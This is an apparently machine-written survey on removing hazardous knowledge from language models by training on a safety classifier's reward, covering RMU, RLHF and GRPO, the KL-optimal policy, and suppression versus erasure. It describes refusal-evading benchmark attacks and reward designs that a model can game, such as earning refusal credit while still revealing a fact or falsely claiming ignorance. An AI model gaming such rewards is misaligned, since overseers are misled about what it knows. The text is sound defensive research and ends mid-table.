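# Using Reinforcement Learning on Hidden Representations to Remove Harmful Knowledge Without Labelled Targets

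## Hidden representations, unlearning and learning from rewards

Machine unlearning means removing some piece of knowledge from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. Most methods start from a specification of what to remove, such as a collection of documents, a list of questions with their answers, or a person's name. Sometimes nobody has such a specification. For example, a developer's language model might give usable instructions for making a toxic gas when asked in the right way. A safety classifier, a second model that reads an answer and estimates how likely it is to be dangerous, flags these answers fairly reliably, but the developer has no list of the facts behind them. The answers draw on reaction conditions, suppliers and ordinary laboratory technique, and much of that material also appears in good answers to chemistry students.

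The developer could block whatever the classifier flags. A more ambitious plan is to train the model using the classifier's score as a reward, so that the model's internal states stop leading to dangerous answers. This plan doesn't specify which facts to remove. After training, the facts might be gone, or they might remain in the model unused, and the developer can't tell which from the model's answers alone.

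### From tokens to hidden representations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions. An attention block reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions, computes how much weight to give each, and adds what it has gathered to the vector at the current position. A feed-forward block then processes that position by itself and adds its own result. In symbols,

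$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden representation after layer $\ell$. Other names for the same thing are hidden state and activation. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

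In the text "The boiling point of water is", the vector for "is" starts with no information about water. As it passes through the model's layers, attention blocks add information from "boiling point" and "water", and feed-forward blocks add associations. The final vector gives a high probability to "100". Everything the model writes depends on these vectors, which makes them an attractive place to intervene. They are also hard to interpret, because each one has about four thousand entries in a model with seven billion parameters, and usually no single entry stands for a single fact.

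A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. They are fixed once training ends and are the same for every prompt, whereas the model computes its activations afresh each time. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \delta W$, and the altered model then produces different activations without further intervention. Steering leaves $W$ unchanged and replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \delta h$ while the model runs.

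Steering and fine-tuning are more similar than they look. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out how a small change of either kind affects a feed-forward block. They found that, to first order, the results differ by a single term, which steering can supply if it acts on the block's output. Their trained edits came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04 percent as many parameters. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that the simplest form of steering, adding the same vector every time, is equivalent to changing a bias, which is one of the model's weights. The two methods are not always equivalent, because fine-tuning the block's output changes only what the block adds to the vector that bypasses it, while steering after the block changes the sum of the two.

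For unlearning, though, the most important difference is that a run-time edit leaves the original weights intact, so anyone who has them can run the model without the edit.

### The retraining standard

Unlearning is usually considered completely successful when the resulting model matches one that never saw the data to be forgotten. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define this in terms of the training data $D$ and the forget set $F$, the part of $D$ whose influence should disappear. Exact unlearning turns the model trained on $D$ into one that is statistically the same as a model trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Because training involves randomness, the comparison is between distributions over possible models, not between two particular sets of weights. Approximate unlearning allows these distributions to differ by up to some tolerance, measured in the weights or in behaviour.

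Retraining takes a lot of compute, but a few groups have done it at modest scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out texts related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the documents. The resulting models scored low on questions about the removed topics, showed no loss elsewhere, and withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. They could still use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the effect on medical text was as if training had used 7,000 times less compute,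 compared with about 30 times less when they filtered whole documents.

Both groups used classifiers to find the texts to drop. The chemistry developer could therefore try to meet the retraining standard by running a classifier over the training corpus, deleting what it flags, and training again. This would require a full training run and a classifier that works on source documents, which is harder than recognising a dangerous answer. It is also possible to exceed the standard's robustness. In *DETER* (2026), suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, on top of filtering, made that knowledge substantially harder to restore by fine-tuning than filtering alone did.

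A deeper problem is that the standard needs an $F$. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that removal in this sense applies to discrete pieces of training data, not to patterns a model has learned across many of them. One example is the ability to synthesise a toxic molecule. Removing a narrow set of documents would leave the ability in place, since the model can piece it together from what remains, and removing a broad set would also remove ordinary chemistry. Yoon and colleagues add that to make a model forget bomb-making, someone has to decide whether to remove only step-by-step instructions or the surrounding chemistry too, which is a policy decision that no training set contains. They would reserve "unlearning" for cases with a precise forget set and use other names for the rest.

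They are right that the chemistry developer has no retrained model to compare against. But most of the literature uses "unlearning" more broadly, for any change to a trained model after which it no longer has, or no longer shows, some knowledge. This usage is convenient, but losing knowledge and no longer showing it are very different outcomes.

### Suppression and removal

Under suppression, the model still stores the knowledge but no longer expresses it. Removal is stronger, because the tests applied cannot recover the knowledge from the model's outputs, activations or weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate level, where training has weakened the internal trace of the knowledge but not eliminated it. The levels correspond to different attackers. Suppression may be enough against someone who can only type ordinary questions, while removal should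 hold even against someone who has the weights, which the survey calls an open challenge.

On this definition, removal is always relative to a set of tests, and a claim of removal is about as strong as the most demanding test behind it. Knowledge that seems forgotten often reappears under harder tests. A better score on the model's outputs is also weak evidence of removal, since *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. Yoon and colleagues similarly criticize two widely used benchmarks: RWKU, which tests whether a model has forgotten real, well-known people, and WMDP, which covers hazardous science. Neither includes a retrained model for comparison. A good score on them shows that the model answers fewer questions, so a model that refuses every question would score very well.

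### Unlearning with labelled text

Methods that work directly on hidden representations existed before anyone used rewards for this purpose, and the best known is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU needs a forget set of texts on the hazardous subject and a retain set of texts on other things. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

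$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_{\text{frozen}}(x) \rVert^2$$

$h(x)$ is the average hidden representation of a text $x$ at one chosen layer, and $u$ is a random direction, drawn once and kept fixed. The first term pushes the representation of every forget text toward the same meaningless point $c\,u$. The second term keeps the representations of retain texts close to those in a frozen copy of the original model, and $\alpha$ is the weight of this term. Training changes the weights of only three layers.

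The later layers then receive nearly the same vector for every hazardous question, so they have little information to answer from. Dang and colleagues showed that the model becomes less confident about its next token and produces wrong or nonsensical answers. When the loss was applied at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, a chat model, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7 to 28.8 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 56.8 percent.

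The collateral damage is mostly to subjects closely related to the target. Li and colleagues' earlier version of the method, CUT, pushed representations toward a direction computed from prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and their expert counterparts, rather than toward a random direction. Under CUT, performance on college biology stayed largely intact but fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that methods of this family disturb all features of a representation alike, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge share much of the same space.

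Chemistry was the one domain in which Li and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge but chose not to unlearn it, because they were unsure that the safety benefit outweighed the harm to the model's general abilities. They had expert-written questions on the subject, so a developer with only an output classifier would be attempting to unlearn it with less information than they had.

### Four levels of supervision

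A labelled target is an explicit statement of what to forget. Methods differ considerably in how much labelling they need, and therefore in what the chemistry developer would have to provide.

| Level of supervision | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| Marked answers | Dangerous questions with the answers to be lost, or passages of hazardous text |
| Forget prompts | The dangerous questions alone |
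| Names or keywords | A list of substances, precursors or techniques |
| A general judge of outputs | The safety classifier and nothing about chemistry |

RMU relies on labelled examples, because somebody has to collect the hazardous texts. The method in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) does too, using harmful prompts paired with harmful replies. It runs training in reverse, through gradient ascent, to make each harmful reply less likely. This method is imprecise. After about a thousand batches, the small test model answered harmful prompts with blank space, and in some runs it also answered normal prompts with nonsense.

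*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses no harmful replies and instead rewards the model for refusing prompts about the thing to be forgotten, such as questions about Stephen King. It also rewards normal replies to boundary prompts, which resemble the forget prompts but deserve an answer, such as the same question about J.K. Rowling. In practice, RULE spans two levels, since the reward also depends on whether a refusal mentions the forgotten person's name.

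*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines a request as only a set of entities, and the forget set as whatever the model knows about them. Turning those names into training material is difficult. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop reproducing a song or a book, where the person asking does not know which passages in a vast corpus support the behaviour. They built forget sets by searching for relevant text. The results varied widely between models and unlearning algorithms, and the suppression was not selective.

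Only a method that uses a general judge of outputs is fully without labelled targets. People or other models did label examples of harmful text to train the classifier, but those labels mark what is harmful to write, not which facts to forget. The training prompts also have to be ordinary ones, chosen without regard to the target. It is easy to break this requirement by accident. For example, a developer who assembles a special set of dangerous chemistry questions to train on is using forget prompts again.

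### How a reward trains a model

The standard way to train a language model on a judge's scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. People first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Next the model writes several answers to each of many prompts, people pick the better of two, and these choices train a reward model, which maps a prompt and an answer to a single score. It learns to make the gap between two scores predict how often people prefer one answer to the other. In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to be maximised is

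$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The policy $\pi$ is whatever the reward trains, here the language model itself. The second term, the KL penalty, is a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the one from the first step. It keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

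In the chemistry developer's case, the safety classifier replaces the reward model used in RLHF. The two approaches are alike only up to a point, but they use the same training method. Yao and colleagues saw the resources this method requires as a reason to avoid it, and reported that gradient ascent achieved better alignment than RLHF in 2 percent of the computing time.

Many recent studies use a cheaper algorithm for the last step, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train an extra network to estimate how good an answer one should expect for a given prompt. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

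$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \delta}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model writes four answers to one chemistry question, and an answer earns 1 if the classifier passes it and 0 if the classifier flags it. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. Training makes the first and last answers more likely and the middle two less likely. One of the two good answers might be a refusal and the other a sensible explanation of why the gas is regulated, and they receive the same +1. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation slightly differently and get ±0.87, a dependence on convention that *OR Else* (2026) mentions.)

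If all four answers earn the same reward, that reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, whether the answers were all perfect or all failures. This is a problem for unlearning because a model that always gives the dangerous answer never produces a safer one to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when training models to refuse, since their models rarely refused on their own. They therefore gave the models a warm start, a short round of supervised training on refusals before reinforcement learning.

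Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. When only one answer in four succeeds, that answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, while the three failures get −0.58 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward prompts on which the answers vary little in correctness. If the classifier outputs a probability instead of a pass/fail verdict, scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce advantages of about +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 would. A difference that may be only classifier noise can therefore affect training as much as a clear one.

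These methods all score finished text. Unlike the loss in RMU, which specifies a layer and a target for its representations, a reward on outputs leaves both unspecified, so training changes whichever weights most readily raise the score.

### Reading hidden representations

The simplest way to examine what such training has done inside the model is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden representations alone. Li and colleagues tested whether probes could still recover the right answers from models treated with CUT, training them on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and testing them on the other half. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge was removed than wrong answers in the output, but the probes were linear and can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

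A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a very large set, and to reconstruct the original vector from them. Many of the features respond to something a person can recognise and label, such as text about viruses. Rathi and Radford used these features to mark medical tokens for their filter. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) instead uses them to control the model, holding selected features at a set value to block hazardous knowledge. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) used SAEs to check whether unlearning had worked. They located the features tied to a supposedly forgotten class, steered the model along them as it ran, and looked at whether the lost ability came back.

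## What a reward asks for in theory, and how far the comparison with RLHF holds

The policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a known formula. This formula determines how often a perfectly trained model would give each answer, but not what its hidden representations would be.

### The best possible policy

For a single prompt $x$, the objective with its KL penalty written out is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

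Because $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The numerator is not yet a probability distribution, since its values over all possible answers add up to some number $Z$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z$ gives the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

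and turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Under this policy, each answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/$\beta$), rescaled so that the total is 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof line by line. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

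Suppose the chemistry developer's model has three possible answers to a dangerous question. The classifier scores the hazardous answer 0 and the other two 1. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the factor for an acceptable answer is $e^{1/0.2} = e^5$, or about 148.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward/0.2) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous instructions | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.5% |
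| General explanation | 0.2 | 1 | 29.68 | 66% |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 14.84 | 33% |

The general explanation is still twice as likely as the refusal, as it was before training, because the classifier scores them equally. The hazardous answer has become rare, but somebody who asks 100 times still has a 79 percent chance of getting it at least once. A smaller $\beta$ makes it rarer (about 0.01 percent at $\beta = 0.1$), though no finite reward brings it to zero. The objective is slightly higher at this optimum (0.762) than for a model that never gives the hazardous answer and splits the rest two to one (0.759), because close to zero, making the answer even rarer adds more to the KL penalty than to the expected reward.

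Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update. The old model is the prior, and training conditions it on the evidence that the answer is acceptable. They also explain that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, which in practice makes the text repetitive and less fluent. For strict bans, such as a chatbot that must never swear, they mention a different target, which gives banned answers zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all others unchanged. The developer could aim for that too, but it is still a target for outputs.

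### Two internal states behind one reward

Hidden representations appear nowhere in this derivation, and a toy model shows what that omission allows. Suppose the final hidden state has only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the question is whether a given pair of chemicals produces a toxic gas. $h_1$ is 1 for every question of this kind. $h_2$ is 5 if the pair reacts and 0 if it does not, so $h_2$ encodes the hazardous fact. As in a real transformer, the output scores are a linear function of the final state:

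$$s_{\text{hazardous}} = -3.054\,h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2, \qquad s_{\text{general}} = 0.693\,h_1, \qquad s_{\text{refusal}} = 0$$

For a pair that reacts, the scores are 1.946, 0.693 and 0, which convert to the old probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

The developer could erase the fact by changing the earlier layers so that $h_2$ is 0 for every pair, or disconnect it by leaving $h_2$ alone and setting the output weight on $h_2$ to 0. Either way, the score of the hazardous answer drops to −3.054 and the probabilities become 1.5, 66 and 33 percent, which is the optimum in the table. Both edits also give the same expected reward and KL penalty. For pairs that don't react, $h_2$ was already 0, so neither edit changes the probabilities.

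The two edited models therefore give the same answers with the same probabilities to every question, so no reward computed from outputs and no set of test questions can distinguish them. A probe can, because $h_2$ is always 0 after erasure and carries no information, while after disconnection a threshold on $h_2$ still sorts the pairs perfectly. Anyone with the weights could also undo the disconnection by restoring a single number.

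Which edit training would make depends on details of the network that have nothing to do with the reward. The hazardous score contains the product of an output weight of 1 and a hidden value of 5. If both could change freely, the first gradient step would move the weight five times as far as the hidden value, so training would begin mostly by disconnecting the hidden value from the score. But the same model could have a weight of 5 and a hidden value of 1, in which case the first step would mostly change the hidden value.

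Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something close to disconnection in GPT2-medium, a small language model. They first located vectors in the feed-forward blocks that make toxic words more likely. They then trained the model to avoid toxic text with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. Training cut the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but the vectors did not change, and every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many small changes across the layers had shifted the hidden states away from the regions that activate the toxic vectors. They conclude that the capability is "not removed, but rather bypassed", and they could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating the vectors.

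Erasure is possible when the training loss acts on the representations. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) attached a small classifier to the last transformer block, trained it to distinguish toxic continuations from harmless ones, and trained the model to make the classifier fail. Their reasoning uses the same linear output layer as the toy model. Matching final states must give matching next-token probabilities, but very different states can also do so, which is the weakness of a reward on outputs. On GPT-2 Small, their method reduced toxicity on the forget examples to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO. However, it requires labelled examples, with a toxic and a harmless continuation for every prompt.

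### What carries over from RLHF

The most important similarity is that both methods train with a judge instead of written answers. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that RLHF and training on automatically checkable answers share one objective and differ only in the source of the reward. A safety classifier is another possible source, and the formula for the optimum applies to it unchanged.

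The penalty on drift carries over as well, and it can apply to hidden states instead of output probabilities. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, leave the model's weights fixed and add a vector $u_t$ to its hidden state at each token. They choose the vectors to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \sum_t \lVert u_t \rVert^2$$

where $R$ is the reward for the finished answer and $\lambda$ has the role of $\beta$. In practice they keep the edits small by taking a few short steps.

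Limiting how far training moves a model from the original also limits how much usefulness it can lose. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) use GRPO to make a model stop mentioning a chosen person. They prove that any measure of usefulness between 0 and 1 can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where the KL divergence compares the trained model with the original. They report a KL of about 0.05, which allows a change of up to 0.16. This guarantee is loose, because a drop of that size would be serious and the losses they measured were much smaller.

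### Where the comparison fails

RLHF aims to change a model's behaviour, while unlearning aims to remove knowledge. If a model declines to explain how to make a toxic gas, RLHF has succeeded even if the model could have explained it, but unlearning has succeeded only if it could not. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, RLHF conditions a prior, which reweights what the prior contains without deleting any of it.

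The model that maximises the reward can differ from the retrained model even in its outputs, because the reward doesn't reliably favour ignorance. A model retrained without the hazardous texts might answer the dangerous question with a confident but useless recipe. A safety classifier could well flag this answer, since it classifies text by whether it looks dangerous, not by whether the chemistry works. A model that knows the real recipe and refuses to give it would get the maximum reward.

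Another difficulty is that the reward scores only the answers the model writes during training. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers per prompt and the hazardous one has fallen to 1.5 percent. Then 88 percent of the groups contain no hazardous answer, so all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The training signal therefore weakens as hazardous answers become rarer and harder to find. The problem is worse for dangerous questions that resemble nothing in the training set, because their answers never receive a score. RLHF has the same limitation, but rare failures matter less there because it aims for good average behaviour, whereas unlearning aims to ensure that nobody can recover a fact.

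Finally, the KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model that holds the knowledge. This is desirable in RLHF, where the reference is mostly good and the penalty preserves its strengths. In unlearning, the penalty pulls the model back towards the hazardous answer on a dangerous question. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows this, because it gives the hazardous answer a positive probability at any $\beta$ above zero. Zaradoukas and colleagues offer a theorem that if every update mixes in a fraction $\alpha$ of the original policy, a baseline chance of forbidden words remains. GRPO does no such mixing, but they argue that the KL penalty, noisy rewards and small groups have a similar effect, and they use this to explain the leakage in their experiments. Their theorem is weaker evidence than the formula, because its formal bound is an upper limit on leakage and doesn't by itself prove that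 any must remain.

Developers can loosen the penalty's tie to the original model. In the algorithm of Zaradoukas and colleagues, each round of training takes the current model as its new reference. If each round reached its optimum, the probability of the hazardous answer in the example would fall from 70 percent to 1.5 percent after the first round and 0.01 percent after the second. However, the penalty then limits the drift within each round and not the total. Developers could also apply the penalty only on prompts where the old behaviour was fine. With a classifier, they could approximate this by dropping the penalty wherever the original model's answers are flagged, though that would not distinguish erasure from disconnection.

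### Unlearning from negative examples alone

Yao and colleagues had already restricted their KL penalty to harmless prompts in 2023, in one of the few direct comparisons between unlearning and RLHF. They argued that a developer with little money should first stop a model from writing harmful text and work on good answers later. Stopping harmful text requires only negative examples, which users and testers can supply cheaply. Their method combined gradient ascent on these examples with the KL penalty, which kept the model's answers to normal prompts close to those of the original model. An optional "mismatch" term trained the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated text.

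They ran their method and a full RLHF pipeline on OPT-1.3B, which was a small model even then, and used a moderation model to count harmful answers. They measured diversity as the share of distinct tokens in the answers to the training prompts.

| Method | Harmful answers, training prompts | Harmful answers, new prompts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 53% | 0.79 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 38% | 0.80 |
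| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.87 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent with a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.86 |

The claim that unlearning beat RLHF at 2 percent of the computing time needs some qualification. Plain gradient ascent had the lowest rate of harmful answers, but most of its answers were blank, which explains its diversity of 0.12 and left a moderation model with nothing to flag. With mismatched replies, the text was varied again and the rate of harmful answers was about the same as under RLHF. The version that combined a low rate with normal-looking text had learned to write "I can't assist it." Unlearning did use much less computing time, but its best result came from teaching the model to refuse, which RLHF also tends to do. The comparison measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether either method removed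 any knowledge.

Two of their observations suggest caution about whether the harmful knowledge was removed. After about 200 batches, the loss on the collected harmful replies had risen above 60, so the model was extremely unlikely to write those exact words, but it still gave other harmful answers. When the harmful and normal prompts had different formats, the model could learn to tell them apart by format alone, which leaves the harmful knowledge in place.

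### Why online reinforcement learning forgets less

Gradient ascent uses replies collected in advance, while GRPO uses online, or on-policy, training, in which the model learns from answers it has just written. Training on-policy appears to make a large difference to how much a model forgets.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, and then tested the models on unrelated tasks. At the same level of success on the new task, the supervised models had lost much of their earlier ability and the GRPO models almost none. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts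 from the new task. It explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 percent in the language models.

Their explanation is that online training can only reinforce answers the model already gives with some probability. With a pass/fail reward, each update in effect discards the failed answers and moves the model towards the distribution of the rest. They prove that, under idealised conditions, this process converges to the always-successful policy closest in KL to the starting point. They call this preference RL's Razor. In the chemistry example, it gives two-thirds general explanations and one-third refusals. The result therefore depends on the starting model even without a KL penalty.

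Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar when they ran GRPO with and without the KL penalty, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. They too attribute the pattern to the use of the model's own answers. In a simplified simulation, they gave the policy two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. The RL objective moved the new peak into place and left the old one largely intact, while the supervised objective drew probability away from the old peak.

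Both groups studied accidental forgetting. For a developer who wants a model to lose specific knowledge, their results suggest that training against a classifier should do little damage to unrelated abilities, but it may affect the target knowledge just as little. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means that the paragraphs keep the same neighbours, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

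It seems sensible to assume that reinforcement learning suppresses knowledge and leaves it in place, until a test on the target knowledge shows otherwise. Nothing in a reward on outputs pushes a model towards erasure, and the model's representations as a whole shift little. The evidence doesn't quite establish suppression, however. The Wikipedia paragraphs had nothing to do with the training tasks, so the 0.94 indicates that unrelated material changed little, as a developer would want, but doesn't show what happened to the material under training. The theorem concerns distance between output distributions, and by that measure erasing the hazardous fact and disconnecting it are exactly equal.

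Reinforcement learning does not always resist forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier studies used tasks that were too familiar to the models or too narrow. When they used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models on a sequence of five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, the models severely forgot the earlier tasks. The usual KL penalty did not prevent this and slowed the learning of new tasks. They attribute this to measuring the penalty on prompts from the current task. Their proof bounds the loss on an earlier task by the KL divergence on that task's prompts.

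This kind of forgetting does not help with unlearning, because it affects abilities that nobody chose to remove. It also makes the choice of training prompts important. If the chemistry developer trained mainly on dangerous questions, the penalty would limit the model's drift on those questions and do little to protect ordinary chemistry. To protect the answers that students get, the developer would have to include students' questions and measure the drift on them.

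## Experiments that reward the text a model writes

The most direct way to use a judge is to have it score the model's finished text, then train the model's weights on that score. The hidden representations change only as a by-product. Lu, Welleck and colleagues did this in *Quark* (2022), two years before GRPO appeared, to make language models less toxic and repetitive and to control the sentiment of their text.

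Quark trains a model in repeated rounds. In each round, the model continues many prompts, and a judge scores each continuation. A program sorts the continuations by score, splits them into bands, and gives each band a special token as its label. Through ordinary supervised training, the model then learns to write each continuation when given its prompt and its band's label. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. To get good text, the user adds the top band's label to the prompt. In one example, a conventionally trained model continued a military officer's biography by writing that he was promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 until 1963. After Quark training, the model wrote that he was promoted once, to major general.

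For toxicity, the judge was Perspective API, an online service that scores text, as the code released with *Quark* shows. Nobody had to list toxic phrases or write better answers. The chemistry developer has the same kind of supervision, a general judge of outputs. But Quark doesn't remove any ability. The model also trains on the lowest band, so it learns to write toxic text after the lowest label, and anyone who could insert that label would probably get such text. Toxicity is also a manner of writing, not a fact, so these experiments don't show whether a judge's score can make a model lose knowledge.

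### How RWKU measures forgetting

Later studies tried to remove facts, and most of those described here measured the results on the RWKU benchmark. In *RWKU* (2024), Jin, Cao and colleagues chose 200 famous people from Wikipedia and assembled questions about them, keeping only the questions that open models could already answer. The benchmark provides the people's names but no training texts covering what the model should forget or retain.

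| Probe | Number | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 3,268 | A fact missing from a sentence about the person |
| Question and answer | 2,879 | A fact about the person, asked directly |
| Attack | 6,984 | A fact about the person, asked in a way meant to get around a refusal |
| Neighbour | 11,379 | A fact about related people or works, which the model should keep |

There are nine kinds of attack, including role play, multiple choice, questions in another language, and prompts that specify how the reply must begin.

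The score for a reply is the share of the reference answer's words that it contains in the right order, a measure known as ROUGE-L recall. Lower is better on the first three kinds of probe and higher is better on neighbours. Refusals and wrong guesses both score close to zero. The attacks help to tell them apart, because a model that has really lost a fact can't supply it under any wording. If a model scores low on direct questions and much higher on attacks, it probably still stores the facts. (This is not conclusive, since an ignorant model can pick up points by luck on multiple-choice questions.)

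### Rewarding refusals

Zhang and colleagues are explicit that their method, RULE, targets refusals and not internal representations. In the warm start, the model imitates stock admissions of ignorance with the person's name inserted, so that "I'm not certain about that" becomes "I'm not certain about Stephen King". After this stage the model also refuses many questions that it should answer. Reinforcement learning then corrects the boundary, using questions about King mixed with boundary prompts, for which GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question around another famous person. Each reply can earn two half points:

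| The prompt is about | First half point | Second half point |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen King | The reply matches a list of refusal phrases | The reply mentions Stephen King |
| J.K. Rowling | The reply matches no refusal phrase | The reply overlaps enough with the original model's answer |

The KL penalty keeps the model close to the refusing model from the warm start instead of the original model, so it pulls the model back towards its old answers less strongly than the usual penalty would. The reinforcement learning took 20 steps per person, or about 28 minutes on four GPUs.

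This reward does not depend on whether a reply reveals the fact. Suppose the question is where Stephen King's family settled when he was 11. The reply "Stephen King's family settled in Durham" earns half a point for using his name, and starting it with "I'm not sure, but I think" earns the full point. The reward also favours claims of ignorance that may be false. The automatic grader that Zhang and colleagues used gave "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" top marks for truthfulness, but that statement is false if the model still stores the facts.

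On RWKU, RULE needed only 12 percent as much forget text as the other methods, and its boundary data was only 8 percent the size of their retain text. The main comparison was with negative preference optimization (NPO), a method similar to gradient ascent but gentler, which makes marked texts less likely than under the original model. All scores below are for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Direct questions | Attacks | All forget probes | Neighbours |
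|---|---|---|---|---|
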